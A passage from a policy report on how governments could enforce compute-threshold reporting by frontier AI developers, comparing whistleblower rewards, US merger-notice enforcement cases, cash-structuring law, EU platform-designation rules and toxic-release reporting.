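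Congress could close this gap but hasn't. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would prohibit employers from punishing staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, was still urging Congress to expand the current proposals.

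In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A rule that only banned dismissal would not protect an employee in that position, so a useful law would also have to cover equity and confidentiality agreements.

### Whether rewards would help

Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after they controlled for other industry characteristics. Something else about healthcare may contribute to the difference, since the study wasn't an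 experiment. But it still provides better evidence for rewards than for legal protection alone.

The SEC has paid whistleblowers across the securities industry since Congress created its reward programme in 2010. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists awards of more than $60 million to 48 people that year. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) gives the previous year's total as $255 million. These figures show that tips lead to successful cases, but not how many of those cases the SEC would have missed without paying for tips.

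Rewards based on penalties would work badly under the state AI acts because the penalties are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so a programme that used the SEC's minimum penalty for rewards would pay nothing. Without that minimum, a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, and 10% of that would be €30 million. States could instead pay a fixed sum for information that proves a report was false or missing.

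A modest increase in employees' willingness to speak could make exposure much more likely. In the earlier example of 20 employees who know the true total, doubling each person's chance of revealing it from 3% to 6% would raise the chance of exposure from 46% to 71%. The penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from about $60 million to $20 million.

Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Far fewer people know a frontier model's compute total, so an AI authority should get fewer tips, and it could sort them quickly by asking for the training run's dates, chip count and location. Employees might also delay reporting a breach until it grows, in the hope of a larger reward. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. An AI authority would need a similar rule, especially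 if its fines grew with each day a report was late.

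## US merger notices: filing before the deal closes

Authorities have barely begun to enforce the AI reporting laws, but American competition authorities have collected merger notices since 1978. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger or acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The companies know about the deal before the authorities do, and some would prefer to avoid a review.

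The Justice Department's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), a complaint against a private equity firm, explains that Congress wanted advance notice because the authorities rarely had a chance to stop a harmful merger before it closed, even though competition law already banned such mergers. The duty to file applies whether or not a merger would harm anyone, so a merger notice, like a threshold report, is not an admission of harm.

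### From the threshold to the closing date

Only deals worth more than a set amount can require a notice. Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026) gives the current threshold as $133.9 million, which replaced $126.4 million on 17 February 2026. The FTC must revise the figure every year in line with gross national product. For deals up to $535.5 million, the size of the companies matters too. One side generally needs at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*.

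The merger threshold rose about 6% this year, so it roughly keeps pace with the economy. The AI compute limits don't adjust automatically, which is one reason they cover more models every year.

The buyer and the seller normally each file a form. They attach the studies and reports that their officers or directors received about the deal's effect on competition. An officer certifies under penalty of perjury that the filing is true, correct and complete. The waiting period generally starts once both have filed complete forms, and in most cases it lasts 30 days, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. If the authorities have concerns, they can send a "second request" for more information. The companies must then usually wait until 30 days after they answer it, according to the FTC's rules.

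Companies that want to close quickly therefore have a reason to file early and completely. The EU's two-week notice gives developers no such reason, because they can release a model without waiting for the Commission. New York and Illinois come closer because they bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file, but neither state makes the developer wait for a review.

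### The fine for each day

A company that closes a deal without a proper filing can owe up to $53,088 for each day it is in breach. The law firm Akerman still gave this figure after August 2026. The maximum usually rises with inflation, but in 2026 the White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 levels (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation.

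The fine for a year-long breach can therefore reach $19.4 million, compared with $365,000 under New York's AI law. For a harmless merger, filing requires a fee, some lawyers' time and usually a month's wait. If these cost the buyer $2 million in total, the earlier formula implies that the maximum fine for a year-long breach is enough when the chance of detection is above 9%. The fine is a weaker deterrent when the authorities would block the merger, because the buyer could lose the whole deal by filing. If the deal would earn the buyer $100 million in profit, the chance of detection would have to exceed 84%.

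### Buying a company in two parts

A buyer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting up its purchase. The FTC regulation *§ 801.90* (2010), usually cited as 16 CFR 801.90, requires the authorities to disregard any step companies take to avoid filing and to apply the act to the substance of the transaction.

In one of the regulation's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, sells them to one buyer through five $12 million contracts completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold, which was $50 million before adjustment. The authorities treat the five contracts as a single $60 million sale because the parties appear to have divided it only to avoid filing.

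Suppose a buyer wants a robotics business worth $160 million in 2026. The seller owns it through two companies, one with the factory and one with the patents. The buyer pays $90 million for the factory company on 2 March and $70 million for the patent company on 1 April. Both prices are below the $133.9 million threshold, so neither purchase would need a notice on its own.

The FTC would ask why the parties used two contracts. Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* reports that the agency looks for reasons other than avoiding a filing. If a foreign regulator had to approve the transfer of the patents, the parties have such a reason and the rule may not apply. If they have no such reason, and a manager wrote that two contracts would keep the deal under the limit, the FTC would treat the contracts as one purchase for $160 million.

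In that case, the buyer should have filed and waited before 2 March. If it files on 1 October and the waiting period ends on 31 October, the breach has lasted 243 days and the maximum fine is $12.9 million. The seller could owe the same amount.

The rule also covers methods that nobody listed in advance. For example, a company worth $150 million could pay its owners a $20 million special dividend just before a sale to bring the price down to $130 million. FTC staff advised in 2003 that such dividends could never count as avoidance, but later withdrew that advice.

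A rule about purpose requires evidence of what the companies intended. A rule that added up everything a buyer bought from one seller within a year would not need that evidence, but it would catch innocent repeat purchases. Lawmakers could use both kinds of rule for AI. California's SB 53 doesn't mention groups acting together, so a rule like 801.90 would help the state count the two sister companies' compute together in the earlier splitting example.

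### The Edwards case

A recent case closely resembles the invented purchase. On 22 July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus later payments of about $1.8 million. That was below the threshold at the time, $119.5 million. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026), the government counted this investment as part of the price in its complaint, which brings the total to about $142 million.

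The evidence came from the companies' own messages. The companies had negotiated the purchase and the investment together and sent the term sheets in one email, and Edwards had written about keeping the deal "below the threshold". The next day, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor in developing a particular heart valve, for $945 million. Edwards also had a motive not to file, because a notice for JC Medical would have shown the authorities that it was buying both.

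In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. The FTC describes the combined $12 million as the largest penalty ever for failing to file. The previous record was $11 million in 2016, according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*. Both companies deny breaking the law. Edwards's share equals 188 days of penalties at the current daily maximum, although almost two years passed between the purchase and the settlement.

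Edwards may have lost more in other ways. For five years it must notify the FTC before buying a stake in any company that sells or is testing such a valve in the United States, even if the deal is below the threshold. A court also blocked the JenaValve purchase in January 2026. In that case the FTC had argued that the missing notice was an implied admission that buying both companies would raise competition concerns.

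### When a company reports its own mistake

Some people miss a filing by accident. The act covers purchases of shares as well as whole companies, and shares the buyer already owns count toward the threshold. An executive who holds $130 million of an employer's shares could cross it by receiving a $5 million bonus in shares.

Several times a year, the FTC hears from parties that have missed a filing. It tells them to contact its staff immediately, file the usual form for each deal they failed to report and pay the fee. They also have to send a signed letter explaining why they missed the deadline, including whether they had analysed the deal under the act and knew about their obligations. They can't ask the FTC to shorten the waiting period, and the agency investigates whether to seek a penalty.

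When deciding whether to seek a penalty, the FTC considers whether the mistake was simple negligence, whether the party filed promptly after discovering it, whether the party gained anything from the breach, and whether it has taken adequate steps to prevent another. If the agency decides not to act, it sends a letter that records the breach but recommends no penalty. A party that makes a first honest mistake usually pays no penalty and only has to make the filing.

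The FTC is less forgiving of a second missed filing. LexBlog describes the case of Okumus, a Web.com investor who called a missed filing inadvertent. The FTC sought a penalty because Okumus had already missed a filing for Web.com shares in 2014. Okumus paid $180,000, less than four days of fines at the current maximum daily rate. Another investor, Rales, was in breach from October 2011 until March 2016, when the waiting period on a corrective filing ended. A breach that long could now bring a fine of up to $85 million.

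This leniency means that a firm that finds an honest mistake months later can usually report it without paying the accumulated fines, which solves much of the late filer's problem described earlier. A company can't safely plan to break the rule once and be forgiven, because the FTC asks whether the company gained from the breach. An AI authority could ask the same four questions when a developer recounts its training compute and finds that it crossed the threshold six months earlier.

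### Taking control during the waiting period

Companies can also file on time and then ignore the waiting period, which lawyers call gun-jumping. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) sets out the government's allegations in one such case. On 26 July 2021 XCL Resources and its sister company, Verdun Oil, agreed to buy another oil producer, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. They filed their notices, but the purchase agreement immediately gave them control over parts of EP's business. XCL made EP stop drilling new wells, and EP needed the buyers' approval to spend more than $250,000. Verdun and EP also coordinated prices for some of EP's customers in Texas.

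The government filed its complaint and the proposed settlement on 7 January 2025, and the court approved the penalty of $5,684,377 in February 2026. The buyers, XCL and Verdun, together owed half, and the seller, EP, owed the other half for giving up control too soon. The FTC probably found the breach because it was already investigating how the merger would affect oil prices, and the terms that transferred control were in the purchase agreement.

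Gun-jumping would become possible in AI under a law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. For example, a developer might give large customers early access and call it testing. The law would therefore need to define a release as carefully as merger law defines a transfer of control.

### KKR's altered documents

KKR, the private equity firm in the complaint quoted earlier, had to make more than 100 merger filings from 2021 to January 2025. The government alleged that it broke the act in at least 16 deals during 2021 and 2022. KKR allegedly altered documents in eight of them and omitted required documents in ten, with at least four deals in both groups. It also allegedly filed nothing before closing two other deals, one worth $6.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's announcement.

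The alterations mattered because they removed information about competition. When KKR bought Emsi, a company that analyses job-market data, it already owned Emsi's main competitor, Burning Glass. KKR filed two internal documents and left out 28, some of which described a "two-player market". A KKR partner had also marked a section on competitive behaviour for revision, and a staff member deleted it. After the merger, a consultant recommended raising prices by about 20%, partly because there was less competition. In another deal, staff deleted 40 of one document's 48 pages.

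A filing with few documents helped expose KKR. In March 2022 KKR notified the authorities that it planned to buy TalentNeuron, another job-market data company, and attached only two internal documents. After the Justice Department pointed out how few there were, KKR withdrew the notice and filed again with two more, including a report to its investment committee that predated the original filing. The executive who certified the original filing as complete had seen that report presented immediately before signing. Subpoenas then produced more missing documents, and KKR abandoned the purchase.

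KKR also reported itself to the FTC in December 2021 for missing two filings, and called the failures "inadvertent" and "exceptional". The government later alleged 14 other violations before, during and after those two. An authority that forgives a first mistake therefore has reason to check some of the firm's other filings before accepting its explanation.

KKR denied the allegations. It sued for a ruling that it hadn't broken the act, described any omissions as "minor, unintentional and irrelevant", and challenged the constitutionality of the government's case, according to Wachtell Lipton, a law firm. On 26 August 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million, Claims Journal (2026) reported. The government had sought $650 million. The two sides had reached a tentative deal for about $250 million before the 2024 election but never completed it.

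The settlement still needed a final judgment. Medina, Whittaker and Lang (2026), in *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*, report that the court approved the parties' agreement on 28 August. Under the Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the public then had 60 days to comment on the proposed judgment before the court could enter it. In the XCL case, the court took 13 months to reach that point.

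The $250 million penalty is the largest ever under the act, but it is only about 1% of the deals' combined value of more than $24.7 billion. KKR may not bear the cost itself. It has disclosed that outside law firms would reimburse the penalty if the court approves the settlement, according to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net. Reimbursement would give law firms a strong reason to check their clients' filings but leave KKR with less reason to change. The government sued companies and investment funds, not the executives who had certified the filings, and the settlement releases KKR's staff from the same claims.

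### How the cases came to light

| Case | Alleged breach | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Genesis | Dividing one purchase to avoid filing | FTC's in-depth review of another deal | $12 million |
| KKR | Altered or missing documents; two missed filings | A small filing, then subpoenas; KKR reported the missed filings | $250 million |
| XCL, Verdun and EP | Taking control during the waiting period | Probably the FTC's review of the same merger | $5.7 million |
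| Okumus | A second missed filing | Probably Okumus's own report | $180,000 |

The authorities mostly found these breaches while examining deals they already knew about. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, traces the Edwards case to an investigation of a separate deal. Nelson Mullins' *FTC Issues Three Important Reminders About HSR Compliance* notes that the FTC has also warned companies that a document they withhold from one filing may turn up in a later one. A firm that makes many acquisitions has to keep sending the authorities internal documents, any of which may contradict an earlier filing.

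The EU's short threshold notice would give officials much less to compare, because the developer can write all of it specifically for regulators. A law could also require the developer to submit the documents that managers used to approve the training run. Staff write those documents to get chips and money, so to understate the compute, the developer would have to alter them or mislead the managers who approve the spending.

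These cases probably make breaches look easier for authorities to find than they are, because a company that makes one undisclosed purchase and never files again is less likely to appear among them.

### The dispute over a longer form

An authority may have to defend how much information it demands. In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer merger form, which took effect in February 2025. The form required companies to describe how they compete with each other and to provide documents from the person leading the deal, even if that person wasn't an officer or director.

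The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged the form in a Texas federal court in January 2025. They argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority and hadn't shown that the benefits justified the cost. Most mergers raise no competition concerns, so a longer form burdens many companies whose deals are harmless to help officials find a few harmful ones. The same objection would apply to a detailed AI notice, although far fewer companies would have to file one. An AI authority could reduce the burden by asking for existing documents instead of new explanations.

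### What companies do below the threshold

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied mergers that companies don't have to report, using a change in the law that raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001. The paper compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. Notices fell by roughly 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers within the same industry then became more common among the exempt deals, relative to mergers across industries.

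The study shows that authorities rarely investigate unreported deals, and that companies respond to the lack of scrutiny. It isn't evidence of evasion, because the companies no longer had a duty to file. Comparing exempt deals with larger ones helps rule out a general increase in mergers as the explanation, although industry codes are only a rough guide to which companies compete.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines drug companies that buy a potential competitor and stop developing its product. After an acquisition, development was less likely to continue when the drug overlapped with the buyer's own products. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, and these were unusually common just below the threshold for filing a merger notice. An unfinished drug has no obvious market price, so the buyer and seller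 have some freedom to agree on a value below the threshold.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found the same pattern across many industries, with about 40% more deals just below the threshold than the normal spread of deal values would predict. The threshold now changes every year, to figures such as $133.9 million, so a preference for round prices probably doesn't explain the excess. The deals just below the threshold also tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more freedom to set a low value. Afterwards, profit margins and product prices rose at the buyers and their competitors.

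These results are better evidence that companies adjust deals to avoid a notice, but they don't show how often companies break the law. A buyer that bargains the price down from $136 million to $133 million doesn't have to file, but it does if it also pays the seller $3 million through a sham consulting contract. The two deals look the same in a list of prices, so a study of bunching can't tell them apart without evidence of the side payment. Edwards's purchase of JC Medical would probably have appeared in such a list as an ordinary deal just under the threshold.

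An AI authority should expect similar bunching below a compute limit, and Wollmann's result suggests that it also needs to examine some of the models below that limit. American authorities can investigate a merger of any size, even one that needed no notice. The European Commission can similarly designate a model below its compute limit, while the three state acts apply their frontier duties only above 10^26 operations.

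### Mergers and training runs

A merger is easier to track than a training run because it has a counterparty, a price and a closing date. The seller usually has to file too and can be fined if it doesn't, so hiding a deal normally takes the cooperation of two companies, while a developer that trains a model on its own chips needs no partner. The buyer and seller also have opposing interests in the price, and they record it in a contract they both keep. A developer calculates its own compute total, and nobody loses money if the figure is too low. A merger also closes on a definite day, and the law can forbid the companies to close until they have filed and waited. But training can pause, branch and continue after release, so lawmakers have to choose which event sets the deadline. The start of the large pre-training run is probably the best choice, because by then the developer has reserved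 its chips and should already have an estimate of the total.

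## Laws that forbid splitting: cash deposits and platform user counts

Both parties to a merger have to file, though both may prefer not to. US cash law instead makes a third party, the bank, report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. A customer who splits a transaction to avoid the report commits a crime. EU platform law also forbids companies from splitting an online service so that each part has fewer users, but it relies on them to count their own users.

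### Why the bank reports

Congress created the reporting duty in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as criminals increasingly used banks. The act lets the Treasury demand a report from anyone involved in a cash transaction. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that the Treasury chose to require reports from banks and not their customers.

A bank has much less reason to hide a large cash deposit than the depositor does. It keeps the deposit whether or not it reports, and any questions about the money go to the customer. It also counts the notes itself, so the customer can't understate the amount. Customers can avoid a report mainly by splitting the cash into smaller deposits, so the law needs a rule against splitting. Reporting can still fail if bank staff protect a customer who brings in a lot of business.

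The closest equivalent for AI is Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud companies count their customers' chip-hours, but it wouldn't cover developers that own their chips.

### Adding up the day's cash

Banks have to add some cash transactions together before comparing them with the limit. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the council of US bank regulators, says that a bank must combine one business day's transactions across all its domestic branches if it knows they are by or for the same person. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day, so if someone pays in $6,000 at one branch on Saturday and $5,000 at another on Monday, the total is a reportable $11,000.

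This rule applies whatever the customer's reasons, but its limits are easy to find. It doesn't add together deposits made on different days, such as $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, or deposits made at different banks.

Other businesses follow a broader rule. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) requires them to report cash above that amount from one transaction or from "2 or more related transactions". A car dealer who takes $6,000 in cash on Monday and another $6,000 on Friday for the same car must report the $12,000.

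Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid a cash report. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. Someone who deposits $9,500 every day for a week to avoid a routine cash report may therefore prompt a more damaging one.

### The gambler and the cashier's cheques

Since 1986, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* has made it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf's case was about what else prosecutors had to prove.

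In October 1988 Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and staff told him they would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one each, and cancelled when bank staff said they would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with the cheques he bought.

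A jury convicted him after the judge told it that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause then covered people "willfully violating" the ban, and the majority held that "willfully" had to require more than the purpose of evading a report. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew splitting was illegal. Ten federal appeals courts had taken the opposite view, and only one had agreed with Ratzlaf.

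The majority also argued that people sometimes split cash for reasons unrelated to crime. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears that reports will attract a tax audit. Others might worry about burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone who deliberately avoids a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions and can hardly complain of a lack of warning. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer knowledge from what a defendant did.

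Congress sided with the dissenters later that year and removed the requirement. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, in FindLaw's copy, now punishes "whoever violates this section" with up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the offender also breaks another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid a report, but not that the defendant knew splitting was a crime.

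The dissenters' argument is stronger for a company that trains frontier models, because its lawyers read the reporting laws. The majority's concern applies more to an individual engineer who splits a training run on a manager's instructions and has never heard of the threshold.

### People with lawful money

The shopkeeper in the Court's example commits a crime under the current law even if she earned every dollar honestly and paid her taxes. She could also lose the money without a trial, because the 1986 law let the government seize funds involved in splitting through civil forfeiture. This is a lawsuit against the property itself, and it doesn't require a conviction or even proof that the owner acted wilfully.

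Critics objected that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power against small businesses. In 2013 it took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and deposited her earnings in sums below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government dropped the case in 2014.

The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would normally stop seizing lawfully earned money in cases that involved only splitting. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in 2015. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 made the IRS policy binding. The agency may now seize money for splitting only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime.

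Officials punished people for splitting cash deposits to avoid a form, even when the form would have revealed nothing wrong. The same could happen to AI developers, since many models above a compute threshold may be harmless. But a missing report delays safety duties, so the authority has a reason to penalise the developer even if the model turns out to be safe.

### Two months to notify under the Digital Markets Act

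The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes competition duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control access between businesses and their customers. The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes all of these thresholds:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year
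- the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three years.

The company then has two months to notify the European Commission, which has 45 working days after receiving complete information to designate it.

The three-year condition gives a company near the limit a reason to keep one year's count low. If it had 46 million users in 2023 and 2024 but 44.9 million in 2025, the presumption can't apply until early 2029, after three more years above the limit. The Commission can designate such a company anyway, but only after an investigation that it tries to finish within a year.

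Companies must count each user once, using log-in data where they have it, and explain how they might have counted too many or too few. They may leave out a month with an unforeseen peak or drop, but not a month with an annual sale. If the Commission doubts a figure, it can ask for one calculated another way.

A company can save money by filing late under this act. A gatekeeper's duties begin six months after the Commission lists its service, so a late notice usually postpones them. If the duties cost a company €1 million a day, filing 90 days late saves it €90 million. The maximum fine for failing to notify is 1% of worldwide turnover, or €200 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. That company gains from the delay if it expects a fine of less than €90 million, which is 45% of the maximum. The AI Act avoids this problem by applying its heavier duties from the day a model qualifies.

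### Apple's five stores

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids a company to divide its services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get around the thresholds, and such a division can't prevent designation. The Commission can demand information when it suspects splitting. The act sets no separate fine for splitting, so the Commission would have to fine the company for failing to notify or for giving false information.

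An annex tells companies which services to count together. Companies can't treat two services of the same type as separate mainly because the services use different web addresses or serve different countries. But services that people use for different purposes count separately, even if the same people use both.

Apple tested this rule in July 2023, when it told the Commission that it ran five app stores, for its phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions, and that only the phone store passed the thresholds. The Commission decided that the five were one service. The General Court of the European Union agreed in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), issued on 8 July, because customers and developers use every store for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps. Apple had argued that people used the stores at different rates and downloaded different things from them, but the court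 attributed these differences to the devices. The Commission had also found that the stores had very similar rules and tools, and that Apple's publications sometimes described them as one.

The court mentioned the need to prevent circumvention, but it didn't have to decide why Apple had presented the stores as separate. It was enough that they did the same job. The same approach can favour the company, as when the Commission counted Apple's operating systems separately because each controls a particular kind of device.

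Apple also reported its iMessage messaging service while arguing that it shouldn't count as a gatekeeper service. The Commission investigated and decided in February 2024 not to designate it. A company can therefore report a crossing and still avoid designation, so it has less to lose by reporting. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) also reported a partial defeat for the Commission under the act in June.

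### ByteDance's attempt to rebut the presumption

The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023. ByteDance disputed its status rather than its user count. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* notice, the company argued that TikTok didn't yet have the entrenched and durable position that the act requires. ByteDance lost in the General Court and appealed.

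At the appeal hearing in May, TikTok's lawyer said that 70% to 80% of its users also used other platforms, such as Instagram and Snapchat, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok, as Foo (2026) reported in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*.

On 15 October an advocate general, who advises the court before it rules, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that the opinion requires a company to cast doubt on the presumption with a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance had wanted ordinary doubts to be enough to force an investigation. If a company meets the standard, the Commission has to investigate. The company has to send all its evidence with its notice and can't add more later. Schrepel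 observes that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies produce new evidence in court.

The opinion doesn't bind the court, but it matters for AI because the AI Act also requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" from a provider that says its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the compute threshold. If judges read the two acts the same way, the notice itself will be a developer's one good chance to argue that its model is an exception. That would encourage complete notices, but it would be harsh on a developer that has to file before training ends, when it has only forecasts of its test results.

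### User numbers that platforms publish themselves

A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them. It makes most platforms publish this figure at least every six months. Because this includes platforms far below the threshold, the law avoids the "null compliance" seen under New York's earlier AI rule.

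The Commission doesn't have to accept the published figure, because the act allows it to use any other information it has. Pornhub declared 33 million users in 2023, and the Commission designated it that December anyway. A low declaration therefore delays designation only if outsiders have no figures of their own.

The clothing retailer Zalando disputed how its users should be counted. More than 83 million people a month used its site, but Zalando sells its own stock there alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting the other sellers makes it a platform. It used those sellers' share of sales to estimate that it had about 30 million platform users. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all the visitors, because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen the other sellers' offers.

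An AI law could adopt the same presumption for compute. Suppose a developer's cloud bills and chip speeds imply 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer says a third of this was used to answer users' questions. If it had logs to prove this, its training compute would be counted as 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Without them, the whole amount would count as training, and the developer would have to report. This would give developers a strong reason to keep good records. If the authority had to prove the split instead, missing records would help the developer.

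### Two related training runs

The cash and platform laws each ban splitting that is meant to avoid a threshold, and each also has a rule that adds the parts together whatever the purpose. US merger law similarly combines its avoidance rule with a rule that counts shares the buyer already owns.

Suppose a developer in a state with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP trains one model for general text with 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP and another for code with 0.6 × 10^26. It sells them as a single assistant that sends each question to the more suitable model. It trains both from scratch, so they would probably count as separate models under the Commission's compute rules. The table compares a ban on splitting to avoid a report with a rule that adds up the compute of all models trained within 12 months for the same product.

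| Situation | Ban based on purpose | Automatic addition |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote that two runs would keep both models under the limit | Breach | Report due |
| Engineers chose two models because they were cheaper to run | No breach | Report due |
| A manager put off the second run until month 13 to avoid a report | Breach, if the authority can prove the reason | No report due |
| The second model forecasts the weather for a different product | No breach | No report due |

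Automatic addition is much easier to enforce than a ban on splitting. Suppose the duties cost $50 million, and the authority discovers half of all split runs but can prove the purpose in only 30% of those. Under the ban, the chance of a penalty is 15%, so the penalty has to be about $283 million to deter splitting. Under automatic addition, the chance is 50%, and a $50 million penalty is enough. If the ban also required the authority to prove that the developer knew splitting was illegal, as in *Ratzlaf*, and it could do so in half of the remaining cases, the required penalty would rise to about $617 million.

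But developers also know exactly how to avoid a fixed rule, like the customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday and again on Tuesday. A test based on what the models do, like the one in Apple's case, would be harder to plan around. It might still miss this developer, who could argue that people use one model for writing and the other for programming.

Lawmakers could reasonably use automatic addition to decide who has to report, and reserve a purpose-based ban for developers that deliberately try to avoid it. Developers like the engineers in the second row would have to report, but this would be a small burden if the regulator responds to a first report only with questions. The largest penalties should require proof that the developer meant to avoid reporting, so that one that simply overlooked the addition rule is not treated like the Iowa restaurant owner.

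## Toxic release reports: what firms say near a threshold

If a penalty depends on intent, officials must distinguish firms that hid something from firms that didn't know they had to report. Researchers have studied this problem using the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the chemicals that industrial plants release. They have also examined whether the reported figures are accurate and what happens to the data when plants drop below a reporting threshold.

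Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed an estimated 2,000 people. Plants report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures.

### Use triggers the report

A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. For most of the 650 or so chemicals, that means making or processing more than 25,000 pounds, or using more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For some substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, the threshold is 10 or 100 pounds.

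The report covers what the plant released into air, water and land, and what it sent elsewhere for disposal. Some plants measure their releases, but many estimate them. In EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a research workshop, an agency official said that engineering estimates were sometimes better than measurements. Plants could also revise or withdraw old reports at any time, and EPA audited only a small number each year.

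A plant has to report how much of a chemical it releases only if the amount it uses is above a threshold. Suppose a factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent in one year and 3,000 pounds evaporate. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, and 3,000 pounds evaporate again. Its published releases fall from 3,000 pounds to zero.

A good argument for still using chemical use as the trigger is that a plant has invoices for the chemicals it buys, while its releases are harder to establish. If releases were the trigger, a plant would have to estimate them to find out whether it had to report, and a low estimate would exempt it. Capability triggers for AI have the same problem. A compute trigger is more like a chemical-use trigger and shares its weakness. A developer that cuts a training run from 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP to 0.98 × 10^26 may no longer have to disclose anything about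 the model's risks, although the risks have hardly changed.

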